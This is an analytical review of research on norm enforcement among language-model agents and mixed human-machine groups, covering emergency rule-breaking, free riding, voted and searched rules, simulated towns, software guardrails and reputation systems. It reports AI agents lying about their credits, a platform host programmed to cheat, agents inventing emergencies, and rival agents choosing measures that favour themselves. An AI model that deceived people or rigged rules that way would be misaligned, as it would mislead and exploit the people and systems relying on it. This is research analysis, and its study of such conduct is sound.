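Judges can agree on the facts and still disagree on the verdict, because the accused may have broken one norm in order to follow another. Andrighetto, Cranefield and colleagues (2013), in *(Social) Norms and Agent-Based Simulation*, give the example of a theatre audience, which should keep quiet unless someone falls critically ill and needs a doctor. They list several principles that agents could use to rank norms:

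- follow the least restrictive norm (or the most restrictive)
- follow the most recent norm
- give the most consideration to the most disadvantaged party
- follow an agreed hierarchy of norms

The theatre example shows how much depends on the principle used to rank norms. An agreed hierarchy would presumably put saving a life above silence. But if the theatre had reissued its rule on silence the week before, an agent that always follows the most recent norm would sit quietly while a member of the audience died. Ranking by date is easy to program because it needs no judgement, and it goes wrong for the same reason. Whatever the principle, Andrighetto and colleagues stress that it has to be public and widely accepted. Otherwise one agent will punish another for an act the other considers its duty.

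A hierarchy settles which norm matters more in general, but not whether a particular situation justifies breaking the lesser one. Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, built language-model agents that make this decision in a simulated town with traffic lights. An agent first lists the relevant facts, such as nearby dangers, what other agents are doing and how far away the nearest officer is. It then gives the situation several scores from 1 to 100, including one for legitimacy, which depends on three tests:

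- Necessity: would obeying the rule cause real harm?
- Proportionality: is the violation as small as possible?
- No alternative: is there no lawful way to achieve the same result?

If the legitimacy score is below the agent's threshold, the agent must obey the rule, however much it would gain from breaking it. If the score is high enough, the agent may break only the rule that stands in the way, and it records its reasons.

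When a café caught fire, agents running on GPT-4o broke traffic rules to escape at 81% of their opportunities. They broke unrelated rules only 2% of the time and went back to obeying the lights soon after they were out of danger. In another scenario, agents who were 15 minutes late for a meeting saw others cross on red and followed them in 4% of cases, because being late does not pass the three tests. When the researchers removed only the threshold, late agents followed in 39% of cases, and agents in the fire broke unrelated rules 21% of the time. The threshold itself therefore seems to prevent many of these violations.

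The comparison with ordinary agents is less informative, because almost any agent that recognised the danger of the fire would have done better than they did. These agents, built on an earlier design, crossed on red in 58% of cases when others did, but broke traffic rules to escape the fire only 12% of the time. Their design rates events by how socially unusual they are, so it gave a fire about the same importance as a red light.

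One success that Yehia and colleagues report is questionable. When officers told agents to hold back during the fire, 94% obeyed, even if their own legitimacy score would have allowed them to go. Deferring to an officer is sensible when the officer knows more, but here it also means waiting near a fire. The study did not test mistaken officers, impostors, officers who disagreed, or disputes over whether there was an emergency.

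PAVE also sets each agent's threshold according to its personality, so that a cautious agent obeys where a reckless one does not. This makes sense for simulating people, but in a working system two agents with the same facts could reach opposite decisions. If they also judged others by their own thresholds, one might punish an act that the other would excuse. A designer who wants consistent verdicts should give all enforcers the same threshold.

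An agent that competes with others can also invent an emergency, just as Ye and Steinhardt's marketers invented violations. Requiring permission in advance would prevent this, but an agent in a burning building can't wait for an answer. The agent could instead act first and then submit its recorded reasons for review. The platform could track how reliable each agent's excuses are, as with reports, and require more evidence each time from an agent whose emergencies keep turning out to be false. Nobody has tested such a system.

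The reviewers would face the discursive dilemma again, in a sharper form. Suppose an excuse is valid only if the violation was proportionate, it was necessary, and there was no lawful alternative. If each of three reviewers thinks the excuse fails a different one of these tests and passes the other two, every test passes by two votes to one. A panel that votes test by test would then pardon an agent that none of its members would pardon. The platform therefore has to decide before the first case whether reviewers vote on each test or on the excuse as a whole.

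## Who writes the rules and who applies them

Someone has to write the rules, including the rule for whether reviewers vote on each test or on the excuse as a whole. In the process model that Yan and colleagues build on, four components detect a regulated action, judge it, carry out the sanction and check whether the sanction worked. A fifth, the Legislator, compares the rules with their results and updates the rules. A designer can give all five jobs to one party or divide them among several. The agents or an authority can apply the rules, or the software can block forbidden actions (regimentation). The rules may come from the designer, an automated search or a vote among the agents.

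### Choosing a group that can punish

In an experiment that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published in 2006, people chose between two groups in every round of a public goods game. Members could reward and punish each other in only one of the groups. Participants at first preferred the group without sanctions but gradually moved. By the final rounds, 92.9% were in the group with sanctions, and free riding there had almost disappeared. The institution only permitted members to sanction each other, and they still did the punishing themselves.

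Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave language models the same choice in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and members of the sanctioning group had 20 more that they could spend on rewarding or punishing each other. A reward transferred one token to its target, while a punishment cost the punisher one token and took three from the target. An agent earned 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished, and 40 if nobody contributed.

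In the table, free riding means contributing five tokens or fewer. The last column can be worked out from the others, because each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total and rewards only move tokens within the group. Any remaining shortfall in earnings must come from punishment.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Free rode | Earnings per round | Lost to punishment |
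|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 | 2.1 |
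| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 | 3.4 |

The first four models answer directly, and the other five reason step by step before they answer. The reasoning models contributed less, but only some of them were free riders. At low and medium effort, o3-mini gave about ten tokens in every round, whatever the others did. At medium effort it also chose the sanctioning group every time, so joining such a group is no guarantee of high contributions. (The rows for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each rest on a single run.)

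The ranking by earnings is different. GPT-4o contributed five tokens less than Llama but earned more, because it hardly ever punished. At high effort, o3-mini contributed well over half of its tokens and still earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed.

The free riders' written reasoning was mostly correct but incomplete. One o1-mini agent noted that the group without sanctions could not make anyone contribute, that the others had been giving about ten tokens, and that it would therefore earn most by giving nothing. In a group of seven, a contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to the contributor, so giving nothing does earn the most in any single round. The agent did not consider that the others might reason the same way, or that it might do better in the group with sanctions. Agents in groups where cooperation collapsed also cited the simplicity of the group without sanctions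 far more often than agents in cooperative groups. Such explanations are weak evidence about causes, because an agent that is about to contribute nothing will usually give a selfish reason. The prompt named no goal, so the reasoning models may have assumed the usual goal of players in game theory, which is to maximize their own payoff.

All these models are now old, and newer ones do not divide as clearly. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models in a prisoner's dilemma, telling each how similar its partner was to it. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching at some point between 60% and 80%. This makes sense for a selfish agent, since a near copy will probably make the same choice. More reasoning brought the models closer to this logic, so reasoning can also lead to cooperation. The free-riding o1-mini agents were playing against copies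 of themselves, but this was not in their prompt.

The commercial models that Zheng and colleagues tested contributed more when they could punish each other, but when they could choose whether to join a shared project, the results were mostly the opposite of those for humans. Neither experiment repeated the choice between a group with sanctions and one without, so it remains open whether current models would move to the group with sanctions.

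### Rules from a search and rules from a vote

Choosing between two ready-made groups is only a small part of making rules. In experiments, human groups have also voted on whether to adopt sanctions at all. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adapts such experiments to language models and adds managers and elections. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) lets agents write the rules themselves and compares the results with those from an automated search.

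Groups of six agents, all running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B, played a public goods game, traded goods, or gathered materials on a grid. Every ten rounds, an overseer removed the agent with the worst record. Some groups voted on their rules. Each agent could propose up to two changes every ten rounds, and a simple majority decided without discussion. Other groups followed fixed rules found by a search program, which had the same model rewrite a set of rules over 30 iterations and kept versions that scored well. The remaining groups had no rules. Each of the three methods had ten runs in each environment, for a total of 90, and another 90 runs repeated the public goods game with different multipliers for the shared pot.

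On the grid, the search did better than voting, but neither method helped in trading. In the public goods game, the search produced three rules, which require agents to contribute all ten tokens, spend one token to punish anyone who contributed less, and announce every round that they will contribute everything. With six players and a multiplier of 1.5, an agent gains 7.5 tokens by free riding and loses three to each punisher, so three punishers are enough to deter it.

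These rules ranked first at a multiplier of 1.5 and narrowly at 1. At 0.75, every contributed token shrinks the group's wealth, but the rules still required full contributions. They ranked last there, with a stability score of 0.477, compared with 0.536 for voting and 0.513 for no rules.

The stability score is an unreliable measure of welfare. It is 0.5 times "productivity", plus 0.3 times the share of agents that survive, minus 0.2 times "conflict". In the public goods game, survival is always one third, because the overseer removes four of the six agents whatever they do. Productivity is average wealth divided by what full contribution would have earned, and that amount falls with the multiplier. Under the searched rules, average wealth fell from 444 tokens at a multiplier of 1.5 to 226 at 0.75, while the score rose from 0.470 to 0.477. The score can rank methods that face the same multiplier,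 but it can't show that changing the multiplier has made agents poorer.

The reported scores also contradict the appendix's claim that conflict, meaning tokens spent on punishment, was zero in every run. Without conflict, most of the groups without rules should have scored slightly higher than they did. At a multiplier of 1, contributions don't change the group's total, so only punishment can reduce it. The groups without rules lost about 13% of their tokens at that multiplier, the same share that the conflict needed to explain their scores would destroy. The table applies this calculation to the other two multipliers.

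| Multiplier | Rules | Stability score | Average wealth in tokens | Share of tokens contributed | Share lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None | 0.332 | 284 | 14% | 12% |
| 1.5 | Voted | 0.380 | 338 | 34% | 4% |
| 1.5 | Searched | 0.470 | 444 | 97% | 1% |
| 0.75 | None | 0.513 | 251 | 1% | 16% |
| 0.75 | Voted | 0.536 | 263 | 35% | 4% |
| 0.75 | Searched | 0.477 | 226 | 97% | 0% |

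On these figures, voted rules did not adapt to the incentives, although Niranjani and colleagues conclude that they do. The voting groups contributed about a third of their tokens whether contributing created wealth or destroyed it. The agents without rules did adapt, and almost stopped contributing at 0.75. They ended up poorer than the voting groups only because they punished each other so much. The overseer removes the poorest agent, so they may have punished rivals to avoid removal.

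Agents under the searched rules hardly punished anyone, so the discovery of peer punishment may not be why the search did best. Because nobody tested the rules without the threat of punishment, it is unclear whether the threat made agents comply or the instruction to contribute ten tokens was enough.

None of the 30 voting groups adopted a rule telling agents to punish each other at their own expense, though only the ten public goods groups had an action for doing so. Yet 29 of the 30 groups did adopt penalties, such as a smaller share of resources for agents that contributed too little, and left them to be applied by an administrator that did not exist. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that a self-governing group is reluctant to sanction its own members, but the agents seem to have been willing to punish and to have assumed that someone else would do it.

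The comparison favoured the search in one respect, because the program optimised the stability score itself while the voters knew only that they should improve outcomes. A fairer test would give the voters the same target and an administrator that carries out their penalties.

### A town whose laws had no force

A larger experiment gave agents a constitution, a town hall and a police station, but again nothing enforced the rules. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated town that their company, Emergence AI, ran for 15 days with ten agents at a time. Agents died if they ran out of energy. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the software let agents steal, punch each other and burn down buildings. Agents could file complaints with the police, but these had no effect. They could also propose laws, which passed with 70%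 of the vote.

Four of the five worlds each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The crime totals in the table come from Emergence AI's web article *Emergence World*, which has the same name as the paper.

| World | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | New articles in the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 12 | 5 |
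| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead within four days) | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 15 | 12 |

Survival had little to do with obeying the law here. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but died because they neglected their energy, while all ten Gemini agents survived despite 683 crimes. The prompt was also inconsistent about violence. It listed punching and intimidation among the ways to regain influence, which agents needed, but also called physical violence criminal. The crime counts therefore partly reflect how each model handled this contradiction.

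In the Claude world, agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals over 15 days. The prompt had told them not to vote for everything, but 98% of the votes were in favour. Akkil and colleagues call this a rubber stamp by their own standard, which treats 55 to 85% as healthy. The agents might have settled their disagreements before voting, but voting gives little protection against a bad law when almost every proposal passes.

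The Claude world also had the most confirmed deception. Agents begged others for credits, claiming to have none left, when the ledger showed they still had some. Such lies are easy to verify, which may partly explain why that world had the most confirmed cases. The lies also broke a written rule, but a count of only punches, thefts and fires would not include them.

In the paper's mixed world, the two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the one whose role was to take risks. According to Emergence AI, Claude agents that had been peaceful among themselves took up intimidation and theft in mixed company, which suggests that a safe agent can learn bad norms from its neighbours. This is the most widely applicable claim, but three violations by a single agent can't show that it learned them from anyone.

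Grok agents changed more, and in the opposite direction. They broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they were the only agents, but in only 0.4% in the mixed world. Being among better-behaved agents may have restrained them, but the mixed world had only three Grok agents, in three of the ten roles, and some roles are more likely to lead to rule-breaking than others.

All of this comes from a company's account of its own platform, and the figures are from one representative run per world. The company ran each world several times and reports that the overall pattern stayed the same while the numbers varied. Its two documents are also inconsistent, since the article gives 352 crimes for the mixed world, while the paper's counts for individual agents add up to 237. The models were the developers' cheaper versions, so the results should not be read as a ranking of the developers.

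### Making violations impossible

Akkil and colleagues conclude that a prohibition in a prompt works only if the model obeys it, whereas a check in the software works either way. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin test this in a rebuilt version of the town. They run the agents on a newer Grok model, because the Grok world had been so violent, and compare a town that punishes crimes with one whose software blocks them.

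Under refusal, the software blocked all 124 attempted crimes in eight runs. Sanctions did not reduce crime in the first comparison. Over five runs, agents committed 191 crimes without enforcement, 267 when witnesses had to prove a report, and 260 when a signed record of every action could prove it. Agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime and rarely did.

When the researchers then let agents report from anywhere, the signed record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witnesses. Crime was lower with the record in four of five paired runs. But sanctioned agents usually committed another crime within about an hour of simulated time.

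This is weaker evidence against sanctions than it appears. A crime typically gained its perpetrator 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so even with certain proof the expected loss was only about 69 points, less than the gain. To outweigh the gain, the penalty would have had to exceed 240 points with the signed record and about 500 with witnesses. One agent, Anchor, also committed 86% of the crimes, and it had instructions in its profile to create conflict through physical confrontation. It treated reports as more conflict and attacked agents that had reported it. The experiment mostly shows that too small a penalty does not stop an agent instructed to misbehave. Refusal stopped that agent anyway, which is the main advantage of regimentation.

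Regimentation can prevent only acts that the software can recognise. Software can block a tool for stealing, but agents in the Claude world begged through ordinary messages, and no simple check distinguishes false pleas from true ones. Blocking one act can also push agents towards another. In a version that allowed a limited number of crimes, agents that had used up their allowance of intimidation switched to punching.

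Blocking violations outright allows no exceptions either. In Yehia and colleagues' simulated town, it would have kept agents waiting at a red light while the café burned. It also hides bad rules, because nobody can break one and find that no harm follows.

Blocking may also stop useful work. The researchers removed only four of 39 tools and did not measure what honest agents lost. They cite CaMeL, a defence for single agents that reduced the share of test tasks solved from 84% to 77%. A society without crime can also fail. One of the first three towns that refused all crimes collapsed because its agents ran out of energy.

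An institution can also remove the opportunity to cheat without forbidding anything. *Guardrails Between Agents* cites a simulated marketplace with 18 agents in which a mediator guaranteed both sides of every trade. The mediator worked better than costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. The paper also cites *CoopEval*, in which contracts and mediation sustained far more cooperation than repeated play or reputation.

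All these arrangements depend on whoever runs them. In their last experiment, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations, one of which hosted the platform. With an honest host, no crimes occurred. When they programmed the host to cheat, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them, and upheld all 55 of its own false accusations against the other organisations' agents. When each organisation instead checked every action for itself against a shared record, the same cheating had no effect.

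The researchers designed the shared-record system, CoordX, and acknowledge that the outcome largely follows from how they set up the test. The agents' reaction is more informative because the researchers had not programmed it. Under the cheating host, the other organisations' agents filed three complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. No agent proposed removing a member of the cheating organisation. Language-model agents may therefore keep trusting an institution that is working against them, at least over two simulated days. A drawback of a shared record is that every organisation receives a copy of everything any agent enters in it.

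### Regulators that revise the rules

A rule that the designer fixes in advance can become harmful when conditions change, as the demand for full contributions does at a multiplier of 0.75. One remedy is a regulator that adjusts the rules while the system runs. Earlier designs, called autonomic electronic institutions, did this with an evolutionary algorithm. *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, by Cheang, José and Sichman, uses reinforcement learning instead.

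Five players draw on a common stock that regrows fastest when it is half full. At that level it produces 3,750 units per round, or 750 per player, but each player can take up to 1,500. The regulator sees how much is left and how consumption compares with regrowth, then sets a limit on consumption and a fine for exceeding it. Its reward is the players' combined reward, so it learns to keep the stock productive.

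More frequent updates worked better. A regulator that acted every ten rounds raised total consumption to about 600,000 units per 200-round episode, compared with the 750,000 possible if the stock were held at its best level throughout. Later in training, that regulator's total fell by about a third, which Cheang and colleagues attribute to unstable learning. A regulator that acted every 100 rounds never came close to 600,000. It had fewer chances to correct mistakes but also less practice, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

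Even ten rounds is slow compared with how fast the players can deplete the stock. If all five take the maximum, a half-full stock is gone in the fifth round. The regulator therefore can't save the stock once a rush begins, and the limit and fine already in force have to prevent the rush. This fits the other main result, that larger fines led to higher consumption in the long run. Letting the regulator adjust the fine brought no noticeable gain over a fixed large one, so a designer could fix a large enough fine and let the regulator adjust only the limit.

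How well such a regulator works depends on how it measures success. In the public goods game with a falling multiplier, a regulator that tracked the agents' wealth would see it halve and could stop demanding contributions, while one that tracked the stability score would see a slight improvement and leave the rule in place.

### When to use which

Regimentation is the best choice for acts that software can reliably recognise and that no circumstances justify, such as deleting another company's files. It requires no reports or fines, so it does not depend on how agents respond to them. If an emergency could justify an act, the designer can allow it and review it afterwards.

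When agents with different owners compete, a central authority is a better enforcer than their peers, who have reasons to accuse honest rivals falsely and to retaliate against those who report them. Cheang and colleagues make a similar argument by comparing open systems to a town with burglars, where nobody can count on strangers to behave well and letting victims fight burglars would make matters worse. But if the authority also competes, the others need a way to check its records and overturn its verdicts.

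Peer enforcement suits groups where only the agents involved can see what happened, or that are too large and scattered for one authority to watch, a limit of central enforcement that Yan and colleagues also point out. It is safest when all the agents work for the same owner, because then none gains by harming another and no metanorm is needed. Fines between peers should still be rare because, as o3-mini's groups show, they can easily destroy more value than cooperation creates.

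Most systems with several owners need both agents that report what they see and an authority that checks the reports and imposes sanctions. This arrangement would also have given the voting groups the administrator they needed to apply their penalties.

Writing the rules can be a separate job from applying them. Automated search for rules is useful when the designer can measure welfare directly and test rules safely, but someone has to repeat it whenever the payoffs change. Agents can suggest rules that a designer would not think of, though their approval is weak evidence that a rule is good. They may also write rules in their own favour. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes an Anthropic experiment in which rival agents agreed to settle a conflict by a performance contest, and the winner had chosen measures that favoured itself.

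Niranjani and colleagues propose, but have not tested, having a search write the first set of rules and letting the agents amend it later. If the agents approve nearly everything, as they did in the Claude world, an amendment should take effect only after it has raised the group's wealth in a trial run under the agents' current payoffs.

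## Enforcement in populations that mix people and machines

Most of the systems described so far contain only artificial agents. But many agents will work among people, for example as forum moderators, remote assistants or self-driving cars, and people and agents can then sanction each other. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that agents that take over roles from people may strain and eventually break the norms and institutions that people maintain. This risk is the strongest reason to build enforcers that resemble human ones.

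### The case for human-like enforcers

A sanction can teach people a norm only if they recognise it as a sanction. If a moderating program silently hides a rude post, the person who wrote it may suspect a technical fault, whereas a reply calling the post hurtful makes the norm clear. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) suggests mild sanctions that machines could use on people, such as stating the norm, scolding or refusing a request. The absence of a sanction can also mislead people. If a user tries out extremist jokes on a companion chatbot and it joins in, the user may conclude that such jokes are normal.

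People also need to predict sanctions to avoid them. They can guess from experience with each other that an insult will draw a stronger reaction than a late reply, but the guess is useless if a program suspends users for late replies and ignores insults. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to make agents' decisions understandable to everyone they affect, including people who never chose to use the agent.

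Finally, people have to accept the enforcer. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) summarises Tyler's theory that people obey laws mainly because they see the authority behind them as legitimate, not because they calculate penalties. If so, a correct fine may do little good when it comes from a machine whose authority people reject. Human enforcers can earn trust by punishing at their own expense. In the human experiment that *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* simulates, people placed more trust in players who had paid to punish a selfish act, and those players were more trustworthy. A program that fines people at no expense to itself can't signal trustworthiness in this way.

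Machines also have to understand the sanctions people impose. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, note that people ridicule machines that break norms, and suggest that machines may need to recognise such informal sanctions. Leibo and colleagues want agents to keep learning from the approval and disapproval of the communities they serve, including from what got users banned in the past. But malicious users can teach an agent bad norms, as a coordinated group did with the chatbot Tay in 2016. Community members may also leave correcting their chatbot to others.

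### Why human motives may not suit machines

These arguments are about how an enforcer communicates, and they do not show that it should decide the way people do whom to punish and how hard. A moderating program can explain a penalty in ordinary language without feeling anger or wanting revenge.

Unlike a person, a machine can be copied. A person who pays a fine may behave better afterwards, but if a company runs a thousand copies of an agent, fining one copy changes nothing unless the copies share what they learn or the company changes the program. The sanction therefore has to reach the company. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) also insists that moral and legal responsibility must stay with the people and organisations that develop and use AI systems. If the judge is a machine too, its copies all apply the same standard, which makes verdicts more consistent, but they can also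 all make the same mistake.

Unlike people, machines also do not need anger to make their threats believable, since an operator can publish the enforcement code. Language models may still reproduce the human link between anger and punishment. In *Outraged AI*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 4,068 language-model agents with 1,159 adults in a game where one player divides 30 points with another. An observer with 10 points can spend between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero.

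People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishing became more expensive. Overall, the agents punished more often than people did. They punished a 16–14 split almost as readily as a 20–10 split, and most were less sensitive to the price than people were. When an observer pays 9 points to punish a 16–14 split, the group loses 25 points because one player received one point less than an equal share. Asking agents to report their emotions made them punish more. The four models are old, and the two that reason step by step weighed the price more than the others. Still, the effect of reporting emotions is a reason not to ask an enforcing agent how it feels about a violation before it chooses the penalty.

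Machines can also monitor at little expense. Fines have to be larger when enforcers miss many violations. A program that reads every transaction can therefore impose smaller fines than human enforcers would need, though people may object to the surveillance.

### A machine that keeps track of reputations

An artificial agent can also influence people's behaviour by choosing whom to help. Under indirect reciprocity, people help those who have a reputation for helping others and refuse those who don't, much as the gossiping agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiments did.

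A justified refusal can look selfish. Suppose Ben refuses to help Ann because he saw her refuse to help a neighbour. Carla did not see that and thinks well of Ann, so she concludes that Ben is selfish and refuses to help him. Someone who thinks well of Ben may then condemn Carla. In this situation, called the punishment dilemma, refusing to help a bad person can damage the refuser's own reputation, and each disagreement can lead to others. Public reputations would prevent this, but people often form their opinions privately.

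Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, used a model to test whether an artificial agent could help. In the model, 100 adaptive agents represent people. In each interaction, a donor can give up *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. Some agents always help, some never do, and discriminators help only those they consider good. Agents tend to copy strategies that earn more and occasionally switch at random. An attempt to help fails 1% of the time, and observers misremember a reputation 1% of the time.

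The artificial agent keeps one strategy throughout. The model varies τ, the share of people's interactions that involve an artificial agent, rather than the number of agents. All copies hold the same opinions in the model, so this share could come from a single chatbot or many copies.

Pires and Santos compared four social norms for judging people. All four count helping a good person as good and refusing a good person as bad, but they differ on how to judge someone who helps or refuses a bad person. Earlier research suggests that people judge machines mainly by their actions, so in the main version people consider the artificial agent good if it helps and bad if it refuses, whoever the recipient is. The table shows what happened when the artificial agent was a discriminator.

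| Norm | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person | Effect of the artificial agent | Highest τ needed if *b* = 3*c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Score | Good | Bad | A small share raises cooperation | 34% |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | A small share produces very high cooperation | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | A larger share produces a sudden jump to almost full cooperation | 58% |
| Stern Judging | Bad | Good | A larger share produces a sudden jump to almost full cooperation | 67% |

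Without the artificial agent, cooperation stayed close to zero under every norm except Image Score, where it was modest. The last column follows from the model's equations. In a population where no person helps, only the artificial agent can reward someone who starts helping everyone. That person gains if

τ × *b* × (*h* − *d*) > *c*,

where *h* is the chance that the artificial agent considers a constant helper good, and *d* is the chance that it considers someone who never helps good. If it always tells them apart and the benefit is three times the price, τ has to exceed one third. Under Shunning, τ has to be higher because someone who helps defectors gets a bad reputation for it, and earns a good one almost only by helping the artificial agent itself. Populations can switch to cooperation at smaller shares than these, because random changes of strategy sometimes produce several helpers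 at once, and human discriminators can reward them too.

The artificial agents' strategy mattered as much as their share of the population. Agents that helped everyone reduced cooperation under Image Score and Simple Standing because they also rewarded defectors. Under the other two norms, cooperation with these agents present mostly stayed at zero. Agents that helped nobody reduced cooperation in most cases.

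The discriminating agent worked by widening the gap between the reputations of people who help and people who don't. Cooperation rose under all three norms. Disagreement fell under Simple Standing and Stern Judging but rose under Shunning, where people had previously mostly agreed that everyone was bad.

Once cooperation had spread, most people helped everyone and left it to the artificial agent to help selectively. This could make the group dependent on the agent. Under three of the four norms, defectors take over without the agent, so cooperation would probably collapse if the operator switched the agent off.

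The model involves no real people, and its results leave out the artificial agent's payoff, so someone would have to fund the agent's help. It also assumes that all copies of the agent make the same mistakes. This prevents disagreement between them, but one error could spoil a person's reputation with every copy. The agent succeeds by following a rule that people also use, but it does so more consistently and in more interactions than any person could. This supports designing agents that follow a human rule without limiting them to human consistency or numbers of interactions.

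### When people punish machines

People can sanction machines too, but may treat them differently from other people. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, had nearly 2,000 people play a 20-round public goods game in groups of four. Some believed their three partners were machines, although all the players were human. This deception let the researchers separate people's attitudes toward machines from their reactions to how real machines behave.

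People contributed less when they believed their partners were machines, by an estimated 2.4 to 4.0 tokens in the basic game. The option to punish raised contributions by about the same amount in both kinds of group, so the gap remained. The option to reward did not close it either, and it disappeared only when players could both punish and reward. Makovi and colleagues suggest that people who had received several rewards from supposed machines tried contributing less to see whether the rewards would continue, and that the possibility of punishment discouraged this. They proposed this explanation after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test.

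People rarely punished anyone, using about 4% of their opportunities to punish supposed machines and 2% of those to punish people. The difference in rewards was much larger. When only rewards were available, people rewarded supposed machines at 47% of opportunities and people at 73%. An artificial agent that learns from human feedback may therefore receive less praise than a person would for the same conduct.

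The bias may depend on how many machines are in the group. When Makovi and colleagues told people that only one or two of their partners were machines, contributions were no lower than in all-human groups. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) similarly concludes that cooperation in mixed groups depends on how partners behave, not on whether they are human.

People want to punish a machine that causes serious harm, even though they doubt that punishing it would work. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Lima and colleagues asked 3,315 US residents about harm caused in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a person. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average wish to punish was 1.42 for machines and 2.41 for people. Yet participants considered the machines barely aware of what they had done (0.54, against 1.92 for people).

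The other questions used a scale from −2 to 2. Participants doubted that punishing a machine would deter it (−0.75) or achieve retribution (−0.89). They also opposed giving machines assets that a court could take away (−0.96) or the physical independence that criminal punishment presupposes (−0.55). They thought machines could learn from their wrongful actions (0.55), but those who believed this more strongly were no more inclined to punish. People therefore seem to want to punish machines for reasons beyond correcting them.

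Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which the legal response to harm by an AI system leaves victims dissatisfied. Deleting the program may not look like punishment, and punishing its developer may not satisfy people who blame the machine. Deterring harm and satisfying victims are therefore separate design problems. A fine on the owner can change how the agent behaves, but victims may also need an explanation, compensation or evidence that the agent has changed, and nobody has established which of these would satisfy them.

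People do not seem to let a person escape punishment by blaming a machine. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025), participants held selfish decision-makers more responsible if they had followed advice from AI than from a person, but punished both groups equally.

### When machines punish people

In *Judged by Robots*, Locci and Massoni (2025) let people choose whether a computer or a person would penalize them. In each group of five, four players could contribute to a shared project, and anyone who gave less than everything incurred a penalty from either the computer or the fifth player. In one version, both had to apply the same published table of penalties. In another, there were two possible penalties, for example 95 or 150 points for giving half. The computer picked one at random, while the human could choose. In a third version, offenders did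 not know the possible penalties in advance.

Offenders preferred the computer to a human when they had committed a large violation and were unsure how severe the penalty would be. They generally considered human and computer penalties about equally fair, but rated a human's penalty as fairer when the human had chosen the milder option. People may credit someone who could have been harsh with mercy, but see only luck when a computer picks the same penalty at random. A machine that reduces a penalty for a reason should therefore state the reason.

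People may also expect machine penalties to be more effective. Participants in *Perceptions of Justice* (2025) judged the same punishment for leaving dog waste or lighting fires in dry areas to be a stronger deterrent overall when it came from an AI judge, though the difference did not hold for both offences separately. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), people rated companies' products and services more highly when an AI system rather than a person enforced moral rules, apparently because they suspected the AI less of having ulterior motives. This advantage appeared in four studies where the enforcer upheld existing rules, so it does not show that people would let a machine write the rules.

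These results weaken the claim that people will accept only human-like enforcers. A machine's lack of personal motives may even be an advantage, though advertising this would be misleading if the operator profits from the fines. But Locci and Massoni's computer applied a table or picked at random, and the other two experiments measured opinions. None of the three tests how people respond when an agent decides for itself that they broke an unwritten norm.

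### What an agent needs to represent

An agent that enforces unwritten norms among people needs more than a list of forbidden acts. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to do or avoid something in a given context that enough members of a community follow and demand that others follow. From this definition and their research on people, they derive six requirements for artificial agents.

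| Property of human norms | What the agent needs |
|---|---|
| Norms require, forbid or permit actions | Requirements that set goals, prohibitions that stop them and permissions that leave them in place |
| Norms depend on context | The ability to recognise the place, time, event and people's roles |
| Most members comply | An estimate of how many people follow each norm |
| Norms vary in strength | A measure of how strongly people demand compliance |
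| Norms can conflict | A way to break the weaker norm when it cannot follow both |
| Norms are connected | Links between norms that apply in the same contexts |

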